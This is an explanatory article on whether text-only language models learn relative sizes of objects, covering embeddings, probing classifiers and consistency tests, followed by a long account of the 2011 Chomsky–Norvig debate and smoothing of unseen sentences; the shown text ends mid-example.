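# Whether language models learn size comparisons from text, and the Norvig–Chomsky debate over statistical models of language

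## Language models, size comparisons and two senses of understanding

A language model is a computer system that assigns probabilities to words given the words around or before them, and can generate text from those probabilities. A text-only model learns only from written text, without pictures, sound or contact with objects. The relative sizes of everyday things are a good test of what such a model can learn, because writers seldom state what everyone knows (a tendency researchers call reporting bias). The results are also relevant to a dispute between linguist Noam Chomsky and computer scientist Peter Norvig about what statistical models of language contribute to science.

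Most trophies are smaller than a suitcase, and a text-only model could work this out in two ways. It could rely on words that occur together. If "suitcase" appears near "bulky" and "heavy" more often than "trophy" does, that association alone might produce the right answer. The model could also have learned an ordering in training, which gives each object something like a position on a scale of size, and compare the two positions. A single right answer does not show which method the model used, and neither does an easy pair such as an elephant and a mouse. The methods can give different answers when common phrases are misleading about size. For example, if sports reporters keep writing "huge trophy", a model that relies on association may judge the trophy to be bigger than the suitcase.

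### Prediction, training and embeddings

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates next-word prediction with the string "so long and thanks for". A model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the model picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the string and predicts again. After "all", the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. A model answers questions in the same way. With the trophy question as the context, its answer depends on whether "yes" or "no" is the more probable continuation.

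The probabilities come from a network with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, the network processes billions of words and predicts each one from those before it. After each error, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the word in the text more probable. In one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, "The room wasn't just big it was" is followed by "enormous". Suppose the model had given "enormous" a probability of 0.05. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability, about 3.0, and an adjustment that raises the probability to 0.10 reduces the penalty to about 2.3. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model could learn from sentences like this that "enormous" belongs on the same scale as "big" but further along, even though nobody set out to teach it a scale.

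Training also produces an embedding for each word, a list of numbers that represents the word in the model. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar embeddings. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic projection*, asked whether embeddings can be used to order things by size. They took 300-number embeddings computed from about 42 billion words of web text and drew a line from the words "small", "little" and "tiny" to "large", "big" and "huge". They then gave each animal a size score based on where the embedding of its name fell along that line.

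A simplified example uses two numbers per word instead of 300. If "large" is (3, 1) and "small" is (1, 1), the direction from small to large is the difference between them, (2, 0). If "horse" is (2, 5), multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and adding the results gives 2 × 2 + 5 × 0 = 4. If "mouse" is (0.5, 4), the same calculation gives 1, so the horse ranks above the mouse.

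Grand and colleagues tried this on 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals by size or cities by cost, and compared the rankings with human ratings. In the median combination, the method ordered 65% of pairs as people did, compared with 50% for guessing. That score is modest, but the human raters agreed with one another on only about 73% of pairs. Patterns of word use therefore carry some information about order, but the amount varies by combination, and cities by cost scored 47%, no better than guessing.

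This result makes the two routes harder to tell apart. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, computed nearly the same score for rivers, mountains and other entities, and they classed it as a surface cue, a feature that can yield a right answer without knowledge of the quantity compared. Both readings are defensible, because the ordering in the embeddings is real and it comes from which words appear near each other. How a model behaves when the association points to the wrong answer matters more.

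### What a probe can and cannot establish

A modern language model passes its embeddings through a stack of layers, each of which produces new lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple predictor that researchers train on those activations to test whether particular information can be read from them. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) writes *f* for the model, *f*ₗ(*x*) for its activations at layer *l* on input *x*, and *g* for the probe, which maps those activations to a property *z*. For size comparisons, *z* would be whether the first object is bigger. A researcher would record the activations for several hundred pairs of objects, label each pair with the true answer, fit the probe on most of the pairs and test it on the rest.

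A good score still needs a baseline, because a flexible probe can memorise its training examples. Belinkov describes a control by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the original probe's. If a probe does almost as well on random sizes as on real ones, its score is weak evidence about the model. Probes also recover a fair amount of information from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

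If the probe passes these checks, the activations contain information about size, but the model may not use it. *f* and *g* are trained separately, and as Belinkov notes, the probe's success does not show whether the property plays any part in the model's predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models' internal workings, mentions "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation does not use. *What do your logits know?* (2026) likewise distinguishes the availability of information from its causal use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) provides direct experimental support for this distinction, since its probes reliably recovered linguistic properties from models that could not have used those properties in their task.

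In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven open models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Linear probes identified the larger number with 93% to 99% accuracy, but the models' written answers were right only 50% to 70% of the time. For Mistral-7B, the probe reached 96% while the answers stayed at 50%, because the model almost always named the second number. These are small models, and OpenAI's larger GPT-4.1 answered 94% correctly, but the gap suggests that some of what a probe can read does not reach the answer. To show that a model uses this information, a researcher has to change the activations while the model is running and see whether the answer changes. Yuchi and colleagues say they did not do this.

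### Orders and magnitudes

A comparative relation is an ordering of two things along one quantity. "Bigger than" is loose in this respect, since a tall thin trophy can exceed a suitcase in height and fall well short of it in volume, so a fair test has to fix the quantity. Write A > B for "A exceeds B" in that quantity. The relation has two formal properties:

- Asymmetry: if A > B, then B > A is false.
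- Transitivity: if A > B and B > C, then A > C.

The relation "bigger than" is transitive, so if a wardrobe is bigger than a suitcase and the suitcase is bigger than a trophy, it follows that the wardrobe is bigger than the trophy, without comparing them directly. The relation is also asymmetric, since two objects cannot each be bigger than the other. Together, these properties mean that a chain of such comparisons cannot lead back to the object it started with.

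Both properties are also hard to satisfy by chance. Three objects of different sizes form three pairs, so there are 2³ = 8 possible sets of answers, of which six are consistent orders and two are circular. Ten objects form 45 pairs and about 35 trillion possible sets of answers, of which only 10!, or roughly 3.6 million, are consistent orders. Someone answering at random would produce a consistent ranking about once in ten million attempts. A model that ranks ten objects without contradiction is therefore almost certainly using some scale, though it may be the wrong one. For example, a model that ranked mountains by fame instead of height would satisfy both properties but give the wrong answer whenever the better-known mountain was the lower one.

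Knowing the order of items is also different from knowing their magnitudes. The scores 1, 2 and 3 put a mouse, a dog and an elephant in the right order, and so do 10, 500 and 501, but neither set gives a weight in kilograms. The order can always be worked out from correct magnitudes, but not the other way around. Grand and colleagues measured the two separately. Their correlation with human ratings depends on how far apart the items are. Their count of correctly ordered pairs ignores distance, so the pair of alligators and dolphins is correct if alligators score as more dangerous by any margin.

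Approximate magnitudes are enough to compare numbers that are far apart, but not numbers that are close together. When Yuchi and colleagues used probes to estimate each number and then compared the estimates, accuracy fell to chance for numbers within about 15% of each other. Probes trained to read the comparison itself generally did better. A model's answers can also show a gap between its knowledge of magnitudes and its knowledge of comparisons. Lehmann and colleagues asked models for figures, such as the lengths of two rivers, and separately asked which river was longer. The direct answers often contradicted the figures.

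### What would count as having learned the relation

Correct answers have to extend to pairs that the training text never compares, because a model trained on the sentence "a suitcase is bigger than a trophy" can simply recall it. Checking trillions of words for every possible paraphrase is hardly feasible, so Lehmann and colleagues drew random pairs from lists of up to 1,000 entities. A list of 1,000 rivers gives 499,500 pairs, most of which, they argue, no web page compares directly. This method does not exclude sentences such as "she packed the trophy in her suitcase", which imply an order without stating it. It should not exclude them, because working out an order from such sentences is the ability in question, and a text-only model needs some evidence in the text to learn from.

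A model that answers no to "Is a trophy bigger than a suitcase?" should also answer yes to "Is a suitcase bigger than a trophy?", provided the objects differ in size. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs of questions about topics such as release dates and geographic position, asking each question ten times. They counted a pair as a failure only when accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors fit a general bias toward yes or no. The failure rate ranged from 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to 0.04% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

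One of their examples shows that a model can fail this way even when it can produce the relevant fact. Asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, and it could give the correct reason, that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. With the places reversed, the correct answer was yes, but it still answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. Arcuschin and colleagues deliberately chose entities with close values, so their rates probably overstate how often a model would fail to compare a mouse with an elephant.

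The imaginary model that ranks by fame would pass the reversal test, so a third requirement is that answers hold up when surface cues mislead. That model would wrongly rank the Thames above the Irtysh in Siberia, which is far less famous but more than ten times as long. Lehmann and colleagues built a set of comparisons in which the more famous entity was the larger one exactly half the time. They balanced order of mention and word association in the same way, and made all combinations of the cues equally frequent, so that a model following any one cue would score 50%. They asked for both the smaller and the larger item, and named the two items in both orders, giving twelve prompts per pair. Every cue influenced all ten models in the study to some degree, and order of mention had the most influence.

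A model could meet all three requirements in more than one way, for instance by retrieving a stored size for each object or by placing both objects on a rough internal scale. Since the requirements only cover whether the model has learned the size relation, probes and interventions are needed to find out how it computes the answer.

### The machine's understanding and the scientist's

Discussions of such results often confuse two questions about understanding. The first is whether the machine understands what it says. Lehmann and colleagues describe one camp that holds that language models build structured knowledge of the world, and another that holds that surface cues drive most of their output. Size comparisons are relevant evidence, but they may not settle the question. A critic could grant that the model's correct answers are correct and still deny that it understands "suitcase", arguing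 that it lacks grounding, a connection between words and the things they stand for.

The other question is whether the machine's success helps scientists understand language. The answers to the two questions are independent. Hardly anyone would say that a table of 300-number lists understands horses, but researchers learned from the experiment by Grand and colleagues that patterns of word use contain enough information to rank animals roughly by size. That makes it more plausible that people, too, acquire some of this knowledge from what they hear and read. A model with a trillion weights, on the other hand, might answer every question about size correctly without helping linguists understand how language works.

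Chomsky and Norvig argued mainly about the scientist's understanding. Chomsky spent some 50 years at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and has been called "the father of modern linguistics", a label he rejects (Open Culture, *Noam Chomsky Explains Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong*, 2012). Histories of cognitive science credit his approach with defeating B. F. Skinner's behaviourism, according to the introduction to an interview on chomsky.info (2012). His early arguments against statistical models of language helped turn researchers toward explicit symbolic rules, which by Jurafsky and Martin's account dominated the field from roughly 1965 until the early 1990s. Norvig, who worked on language models at Google, recalls in his essay *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* that he spent about 14 years trying to make logical rules work before he turned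 to probabilities.

The debate began at an MIT symposium in May 2011, when the psychologist Steven Pinker asked Chomsky about the growing use of probabilistic methods. In the transcript, Language Log's *Keynote Panel*, Chomsky objected to treating a close approximation of unanalysed data as a scientific achievement. His answer did not depend on whether a machine understands anything. Norvig replied that science has always included accurate description as well as insight. He also defended the models on technical points, including smoothing, which gives word sequences never seen in training a probability above zero. By Chomsky's standard, a model that ranks trophies and suitcases correctly has only matched the data, and it becomes scientifically interesting only when someone can explain what in the text or the model made the ranking possible.

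## The 2011 exchange between Chomsky and Norvig

Pinker asked Chomsky the last question of the symposium's opening panel, which brought together six pioneers of linguistics, artificial intelligence and neuroscience for MIT's 150th anniversary. In the transcript, MIT's *Brains, Minds and Machines*, co-organiser Tomaso Poggio listed recent successes such as Google search and Watson, a computer that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He said each performed at human level in a narrow area but none was intelligent, and he called for a new effort in basic research.

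Near the end, Pinker, who was moderating, turned to Chomsky and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. He described a common account in which AI and cognitive science were coming to rely more and more on probabilities learned from huge amounts of experience. Probabilities had played little part in the classic work, including generative grammar, the approach Chomsky founded. Pinker left his question unfinished and invited Chomsky to complete it. Time ran out after Chomsky's answer, so Minsky never replied.

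### What Chomsky accepted

Chomsky said that statistical work on language had produced some successes and many failures. The successes he knew of combined statistics with known properties of language. He gave the example of how a child finds words in continuous speech. Speakers seldom pause between words, but some sounds predict the next one better than others. In "pretty baby", "pre" makes "tty" fairly likely, while almost anything can follow "tty". A learner could track these transitional probabilities, the chances of each sound given what came before, and place a word boundary wherever they drop.

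Chomsky had written about this method in 1955 and assumed it worked. His former student Charles Yang later showed that in English it basically finds syllables. The results are much better if the learner also assumes each word has one main stress. In "big dogs bark" all three syllables carry stress, so they must belong to three words. Chomsky also cited newer work in which the results improved again when the learner used larger units of pitch and stress, which are related to sentence structure. He accepted counting here because the learner combined the counts with a fact about how words sound.

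### Bees, leaves and "unanalyzed data"

Chomsky objected to statistical work that ignores the structure of language. He said such work succeeds only in a sense new in the history of science, by "approximating unanalyzed data". He compared it with studying bees from film. Bee scientists run complex experiments, such as having bees fly to an island to see whether they leave an odour trail. Someone could instead film many swarms, analyse the recordings statistically and predict what the bees would do next. Chomsky said these predictions would be better than the scientists' own, but the scientists would not care.

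He made the same point about physics. Enough film of leaves blowing about outside his office window would allow better predictions of the scene than anyone in the physics department could make. (MIT's transcript has bees outside the window, but Language Log has leaves, which Chomsky had also used in a lecture the year before.)

Chomsky therefore granted from the start that statistical models may predict very well, but he objected to leaving the data "unanalyzed". A film of a falling leaf records the combined effects of gravity, wind and the leaf's shape, and a model can predict well without separating them. Physicists isolate one cause by imagining balls on frictionless planes, which do not exist. A collection of text also combines the effects of several causes. In the 2010 lecture, which the linguist Mark Liberman quotes in Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science*, Chomsky named memory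 limits as one factor that an analysis should separate out. Lehmann and colleagues did something similar for size comparisons when they balanced fame and other surface cues.

### A misread press report

Most people first learned of the remarks from the press. *Technology Review* reported that Chomsky had derided machine-learning researchers who use statistics to mimic behaviour but "who don't try to understand the meaning of that behavior". This criticism is of the researchers, not of machines that produce sentences without knowing what they mean. The longer extract in Language Log's *Norvig channels Shannon contra Chomsky* compares the researchers with scientists who simulate a bee's dance without asking why the bee behaves that way. Big Think's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Failure?* likewise reported that Chomsky wanted AI researchers to understand human thought and not just mimic it.

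The phrase about meaning does not appear in the transcript. Scientific American came closer to what Chomsky said by quoting his words about approximating data. His 2011 remarks were about scientists' understanding, so citing them as an argument that language models lack understanding changes their subject.

Norvig wrote his reply in response to the *Technology Review* report and later added a quotation from the transcript. Barbara Partee, a linguist on the panel, thought she had seen him in the audience, so he may have heard the whole answer. His quotation joins Chomsky's opening remark about successes and failures directly to the complaint about a novel notion of success, leaving out the discussion of word boundaries in between. The omission matters because Norvig goes on to say that Chomsky dismisses all probabilistic models, when Chomsky endorses one in the transcript.

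### Norvig's five points

In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, Norvig summarizes Chomsky's position as five claims and answers each. The fourth claim involves Markov models, which predict the next word from a fixed number of preceding words.

| Claim Norvig attributes to Chomsky | Norvig's answer |
|---|---|
| Engineering success is irrelevant to science. | It is evidence, though not proof, of a scientifically successful model. |
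| Accurate description is mere butterfly collecting, and science looks for principles. | Science needs both facts and theories, and gathering facts has been most of the work. |
| Statistical models are incomprehensible and give no insight. | Nobody can read billions of parameters, but researchers can study where a model succeeds, where it fails and how it learns from more data. |
| People do not choose words from a probability table. They turn a meaning into a sentence structure and then into words. | Markov models cannot handle all of language, but neither can sentence structures without probabilities. |
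| Statistical models provably cannot learn language, so it must be innate. | The proof, known as Gold's theorem, concerns a different task from the one children face. |

Only the first two claims are close to what Chomsky said at the symposium. Norvig based the rest on Chomsky's earlier writings. Liberman, who took courses from Chomsky as a student, thought Norvig's reconstruction was mostly accurate.

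On engineering, Norvig pointed out that statistical methods had come to dominate computational linguistics. He estimated that work based on the ideas of Claude Shannon, who modelled text with word probabilities in the 1940s, brings in several trillion dollars a year, and work based on Chomsky's theories well under a billion. These figures show that the methods are useful, which Chomsky had not denied. As an example of usefulness without understanding, Patrick Winston, a computer scientist on the same panel as Chomsky, had said that the Romans could improve their catapults, but nobody understood catapults until Newtonian mechanics.

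### "I before E" and the handshakes

Norvig's better arguments are about whether statistical models give insight. He first distinguishes statistical models, which are fitted to data, from probabilistic models, which output probabilities, because people often confuse the two. Newton's law of gravitation is statistical, because physicists estimate the gravitational constant from imperfect measurements, but it is not probabilistic. The ideal gas law summarises uncertainty about billions of molecules, yet it gives insight that tracking each molecule would not. Since Chomsky could hardly object to either law, Norvig concludes that Chomsky's real objection is to models with enormous numbers of parameters.

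To compare a rule with a statistical model, Norvig took the spelling rule "I before E except after C" and checked it against a trillion words of English text. His figures give the probability that a word contains each sequence of letters:

| | IE | EI |
|---|---|---|
| After C | 0.0014 | 0.0005 |
| After any other letter | 0.0163 | 0.0041 |
| Total | 0.0177 | 0.0046 |

(The essay prints 0.163 in place of 0.0163, but Norvig's calculation uses the smaller number, which is the only one that fits the total.)

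The short rule "I before E" is right in 0.0177 out of 0.0223 cases, an accuracy that Norvig gives as 0.793. Adding "except after C" changes the answer only for words with a C before the two letters. The longer rule correctly handles the 0.0005 with CEI, such as "receive", but gets the 0.0014 with CIE wrong, such as "science" and "species". It is therefore less accurate overall, at 0.0168 out of 0.0223 cases, or 0.753, which is hard to notice without counting.

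Norvig does not claim that the letter counts explain English spelling, which puts him closer to Chomsky than the tone of the debate suggests. He says a table of every four-letter sequence could be ten times more accurate and still offer no concise insight. For that, a model would need to include information about speech sounds, syllables and the languages that words came from. For example, some versions of the rule apply only where the letters make an "ee" sound. Under those versions, "species" is the only one of his four listed exceptions that remains, because "science", "society" and "ancient" drop out. The letter counts mix several sounds together, and sorting them by sound would be an analysis in Chomsky's sense.

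Norvig's other example is the custom that US Supreme Court justices all shake hands with one another when they meet. He gives three ways of finding the number of handshakes among *n* justices:

- Each justice shakes hands with *n* − 1 others, and this counts every handshake twice, so the answer is *n*(*n* − 1)/2.
- Each justice counts only handshakes with more junior colleagues, and the total is 0 + 1 + 2 and so on up to *n* − 1.
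- A table lists the answer for every number from 0 to 9.

The two formulas and the table all give 36 handshakes for nine justices. Norvig argues that they are the same theory because they give the same answer in every possible case, so any reason to prefer one must come from something other than the theory itself. He then concedes that the formulas are more useful if Congress adds a justice. This concession is larger than he suggests, because the formulas give 45 for ten justices, but the table has no entry. Someone who knows that every pair shakes hands once can work out the new case without watching it, which is much of what people want from an explanation.

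The same formula applies to size comparisons. A list of 1,000 rivers has 499,500 pairs, and a system could store a separate answer for each pair or store only the 1,000 lengths. If it stored the lengths, it would need only one more number to compare a new river with all the others.

### Interpretation and probability

Norvig answers the fourth claim by distinguishing speaking from listening. A speaker knows what she wants to say, so a theory of speaking might not need probabilities, but a listener has to decide what the speaker most likely meant from a noisy, ambiguous signal. Suppose the last word of "she ate a ripe …" sounds a little more like "bear" than "pear", so that the sound has a probability of 0.6 if the word was "bear" and 0.4 if it was "pear". If "pear" has a probability of 0.02 in this context and "bear" 0.0001, the listener multiplies the two probabilities for each word and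 gets 0.008 for "pear" and 0.00006 for "bear". The context outweighs the sound, making "pear" more than a hundred times as likely as "bear".

Yarden Katz put a similar idea to Chomsky in *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong* (2012). Katz suggested that the mind might contain rich rules and symbols, with probability theory linking them to noisy data. Chomsky replied that there was nothing wrong with probability or statistics, and that the question was what one used them for. He argued that statistical analysis cannot explain how an infant picks out language from the surrounding noise, because an ape can do roughly the same analysis but learns no language.

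The ape example supports a weaker conclusion than the one Chomsky drew. If apes and infants are equally good at statistics and only infants learn to speak, infants must have something apes lack. But infants may also use statistics, as the learner does in the word-boundary method Chomsky praised in 2011.

Probabilities also bring in knowledge of the world, including the sizes of objects. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" is ambiguous until the listener considers which object being too big would cause the problem. In a 2005 speech that Language Log reproduces, the computational linguist Martin Kay argued that resolving such ambiguities depends on facts about the world, not on linguistics, and that statistical systems use the frequencies of nearby words in place of those facts. Kay called this an "ignorance model" and thought it hopelessly inadequate. Whether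 a text-only model can recover sizes is a partial test of that judgement, because a model that recovers them has obtained some of the missing facts from words alone.

### Chomsky's position in 2012

In his 2012 interview with Katz, Chomsky discussed the film of the view from a window and a way of forecasting the weather. The method starts with guesses, such as that tomorrow's weather will be like yesterday's in Cleveland, and repeatedly corrects them against the results. He said the forecasts would be pretty good, but that meteorologists want to understand how the weather works. In his view, accurate prediction and understanding are different concepts of success, and science since Galileo has pursued understanding. He also softened his 2011 claim that he knew of nothing like the statistical notion of success in the history of science, allowing that there were "things like it in the past".

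Chomsky illustrated the understanding he had in mind with the sentence "Instinctively, eagles that fly swim". Listeners connect "instinctively" with "swim", although "fly" is nearer and would make more sense. They choose the verb that is most prominent in the sentence's structure, which is harder to compute than finding the nearest verb. A large enough collection of text might show this pattern, but Chomsky wanted to know why people use the harder method. He proposed that the mental system that builds sentences has no access to word order, which is added only when people speak or sign. The interview only sketches the evidence for this bold hypothesis, but the hypothesis applies beyond the examples that prompted it.

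Chomsky was broadly sympathetic to the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the task a system performs, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. In Marr's terms, a model's accuracy at size comparison describes how well it performs the task, while whether it uses stored sizes or a rough internal scale is a question about its procedure.

### Whether prediction is evidence of a right theory

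Norvig took the "two cultures" of his title from the statistician Leo Breiman. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) pictures nature as a box that turns inputs, such as a patient's test results, into outputs, such as whether the patient survives. Researchers in the data modelling culture assume that the inside of the box has a fairly simple form, such as a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise, and use the data to estimate the weights. Those in the algorithmic modelling culture treat the inside as unknown. They look for any function that predicts the outputs well, and judge it on data they held back from training. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data modelling culture, and argued that their conclusions were often about their models and not about nature.

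Norvig thinks Chomsky objects mainly to algorithmic modelling. That seems right, but Chomsky does not belong to the data modelling culture either. A data modeller should worry when a model fits badly, whereas Chomsky expects a good theory of language to fit raw usage badly, because many other factors affect what people say.

Breiman's evidence that prediction can lead to understanding includes a study of 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 measurements for each. Predicting that everyone would survive was wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression, a standard data model, was wrong 17.4% of the time, and judging by its weights, measurements 7 and 11 were the most important. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was wrong 12.3% of the time. To see what the forest relied on, Breiman scrambled one measurement at a time and recorded how much the error rose. The error rose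 most for measurements 12 and 17, and a forest using either one alone was wrong 14.3% of the time, less often than the regression with all 19. A regression using only 7 and 11 was wrong 22.9% of the time, more often than predicting that everyone would survive.

This result is good evidence for Norvig's claim that researchers can learn from a model they cannot interpret. The less accurate model was easier to interpret, and its interpretation was misleading. However, measurements 12 and 17 rise and fall together, so either can replace the other. Accuracy alone therefore cannot show which of them affects survival, or whether both reflect something else.

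Breiman described a more general version of this problem, which he named the Rashomon effect after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. He trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting points and got 32 distinct solutions. They had about the same error, but each gave a different picture of the data, and at most one of them could be right. Chomsky's interview includes a similar example. Around 1640 an experimenter planted a willow branch in dried, weighed soil and gave it only water. The tree grew, the soil weighed the same as before, and the experimenter concluded that water had turned into wood. The theory correctly predicted the weight of the soil, but it was wrong because plants also take in material from the air, which nobody knew yet.

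Accurate prediction is therefore evidence for a theory to the extent that rival theories would have predicted something else. Changing the conditions is often the best way to tell rival theories apart. In a comment on Breiman's paper, the statistician David Cox accepted that a black box might be the better choice for forecasting floods in real time. But he doubted that one could predict how cancer rates would change if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays, since the available data don't include such a reduction. Breiman quoted this passage in his reply and agreed. In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, Judea Pearl (2020) recalls a related dissatisfaction when he first read the paper. Breiman seemed to him to be trying to distinguish describing data from modelling what produces them, but put too much emphasis on prediction.

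Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, connects Breiman's later views with his consulting work. Chomsky might have approved of one of the consulting projects, in which Breiman's team had to detect chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra, which record the weights of a molecule's fragments. Standard methods were hard to adapt to the data, so the team researched the typical signs of chlorine and turned them into 1,500 yes-or-no questions for a decision tree. Like the method for finding word boundaries, the tree combined statistics with knowledge of the subject, and it was right 95% of the time.

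### Journal abstracts and real bee science

To test Chomsky's claim about the history of science, Norvig looked at the titles and abstracts in the then-current issues of *Science* and *Cell*, and at the 2010 Nobel Prizes in science. He judged that all were more about accurately modelling the world than providing insight, although all had some theoretical component. He admitted that the categories were vague and that he might be biased.

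The survey does not answer Chomsky's point, because accurate modelling differs from approximating unanalysed data. The one abstract that Norvig quotes in full shows the difference. It describes light-emitting devices in which the electrode's energy level, about 4.7 electron volts, is too low for the light-emitting material, whose level is about 6. The researchers treated the electrode with chlorine, which raised its level above 6.1, and built a device with an efficiency of up to 54%. Norvig sees mainly measurements here, but the researchers changed one property because in theory the mismatch was a problem, and they used the measurements to test whether they were right. This is close to the kind of experiment that Chomsky considers real science.

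Liberman's criticism in Language Log is more effective because he separates two arguments that Chomsky treats as one. Chomsky values explanation over prediction as the goal of science, and as a method he prefers contrived experiments to observing things in their natural state. Liberman largely accepts that explanation is the key motive, but he shows that the argument about method fails for Chomsky's own example.

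Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on bee communication, began studying bees closely after a scientist using laboratory apparatus had concluded that they were colour-blind. Von Frisch doubted this because he had seen how bees respond to bright flowers. His student Martin Lindauer recorded a single bee's activities in detail over its 25-day life. In 2005 a team glued small radar transponders to bees to measure how well they followed the directions in another bee's dance. It tracked only 17 foragers, and Liberman suspects that bee scientists would be delighted to have tracks of millions. These researchers needed large amounts of natural observation to learn how bees navigate and divide their work.

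A reader of Liberman's post added that Kepler worked out the laws of planetary motion from Tycho Brahe's observations, and that Newton explained them only later. This is a better precedent than Norvig's journals because the accurate description came first and gave Newton's theory something definite to explain. Another reader objected that Newton's theory predicted the effects of gravity without saying what caused it. Liberman replied that deriving complex motions from a few simple laws still seems more explanatory than fitting a regression. On this view, explanation is partly a matter of degree, and a theory explains more when a few assumptions account for many facts that are not obvious from them.

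Norvig gives too little weight to this kind of explanation when he compares Chomsky with Bill O'Reilly, a television host who said nobody could explain the tides. Norvig answers that gravity explains them, and that any further question of why they happen belongs to religion or philosophy. But Chomsky was asking about mechanism, like someone who asks why there are tides and accepts gravity as the answer.

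Liberman also suggests that Chomsky is so dismissive of prediction because he associates it with statistical language models, which he has long believed cannot even describe the structure of sentences, let alone explain it. Unlike a preference for one kind of science over another, this belief can be tested, because it is about what the models can do.

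## Giving a probability to a sentence never seen before: "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously"

Chomsky's best-known argument against statistical models of grammar uses two strings of five words, which he discussed in *Syntactic Structures* (1957):

1. Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
2. Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Neither "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor its reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", makes sense, but English speakers accept the first as a sentence and reject the second. *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously* (Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues, 2018) describes other signs of the difference. People say the first string with normal intonation and remember it after hearing it once or twice. They say the second like a list and struggle to remember it even after several repetitions.

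Chomsky assumed that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English. He argued that a statistical model would therefore rule out both "on identical grounds as equally 'remote' from English". Since speakers can tell them apart, he concluded that being grammatical is different from being statistically close to English.

In 1969 Chomsky went further and called the "probability of a sentence" an "entirely useless" notion. In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, Norvig takes the main argument to be that any new sentence must have a probability of zero, which cannot be right because people produce new sentences all the time. Chomsky made the remark in a slightly different context, while criticising the idea that knowing a language consists of dispositions to say certain things in certain circumstances. He was discussing the chance that he himself would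 produce a given sentence, which is tiny for almost any sentence and so is little evidence of what he knows. The 1957 argument, however, requires the probability to be exactly zero.

### From unseen to impossible

Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, points out that the argument relies on the unstated assumption that a model must give a probability of zero to anything missing from its training text. A model that uses only relative frequencies does this. If "green" occurs 1,000 times in the text and "ideas" never follows it, the estimated probability of "ideas" after "green" is 0/1,000. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities at each step, so one zero makes the total zero, and both of Chomsky's strings get the same score.

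Pereira compares this mistake to fitting an overly complicated curve to measurements. The curve passes through every point, but it also fits chance variation in the sample, so it predicts new measurements worse than a simpler curve that misses some points. Using relative frequencies as probabilities has the same fault, because it treats a gap in the sample as a fact about English.

The remedy is smoothing, which takes some probability from word pairs that occur in the text and gives it to pairs that do not. The simplest version, called add-one or Laplace smoothing, adds one imaginary sighting of every possible pair:

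probability of the second word after the first = (count of the pair + 1) / (count of the first word + vocabulary size)

If "green" occurs 1,000 times and the vocabulary has 10,000 words, the probability of "ideas" after "green" becomes (0 + 1) / (1,000 + 10,000), or 1/11,000. The vocabulary size is added to the denominator because each of the 10,000 words that could come next gets one imaginary sighting, and their probabilities must still add up to 1.

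| Times the pair occurs | Probability without smoothing | Probability with add-one smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.0092 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00018 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.00009 |

Add-one smoothing is crude: if 300 different words follow "green" in the text, it gives 88% of the probability to the 9,700 that never do. A better method, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, estimates the share for unseen pairs from the number of pairs that occur exactly once. If "green" occurs 1,000 times and 200 words follow it exactly once, the method sets aside about 20% for words that never follow it. As Pereira notes, Good published the method in 1953, four years before *Syntactic Structures*.

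Smoothing removes the zero probabilities, but it would not be enough to tell the two strings apart by grammar if Chomsky were right that no part of either had occurred. Under add-one smoothing, the probability of an unseen pair depends only on how common its first word is. "Green", "ideas" and "sleep" each begin one pair in both strings, so they affect both probabilities equally. Any difference comes from how common "colorless" and "furiously" are, which has nothing to do with grammar. To prefer the grammatical string because of its grammar, a model needs information about which kinds of words follow which.

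### Word classes and old books

Pereira's model gets this information from word classes. He and Lawrence Saul had described the method in *Aggregate and mixed-order Markov models for statistical language processing*. The model uses the current word to guess a class, and the class to guess the next word:

P(next word | current word) = sum over all classes of P(class | current word) × P(next word | class)

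The model learns the classes from the training text. Training starts with arbitrary probabilities and repeatedly adjusts them to make the text more probable. Pereira used 16 classes, so words that come before similar words had to share them. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the model needs about 320,000 probabilities, compared with 100 million for a full table of word pairs.

A two-class example with invented numbers shows how the model can score a word pair it has never seen. Suppose words in class A tend to follow adjectives and words in class B tend to follow nouns.

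- **"Green ideas":** "green" leads to class A with a probability of 0.8 and to class B with 0.2. Class A produces "ideas" with a probability of 0.002 and class B with 0.0001. The total is 0.8 × 0.002 + 0.2 × 0.0001 = 0.00162.
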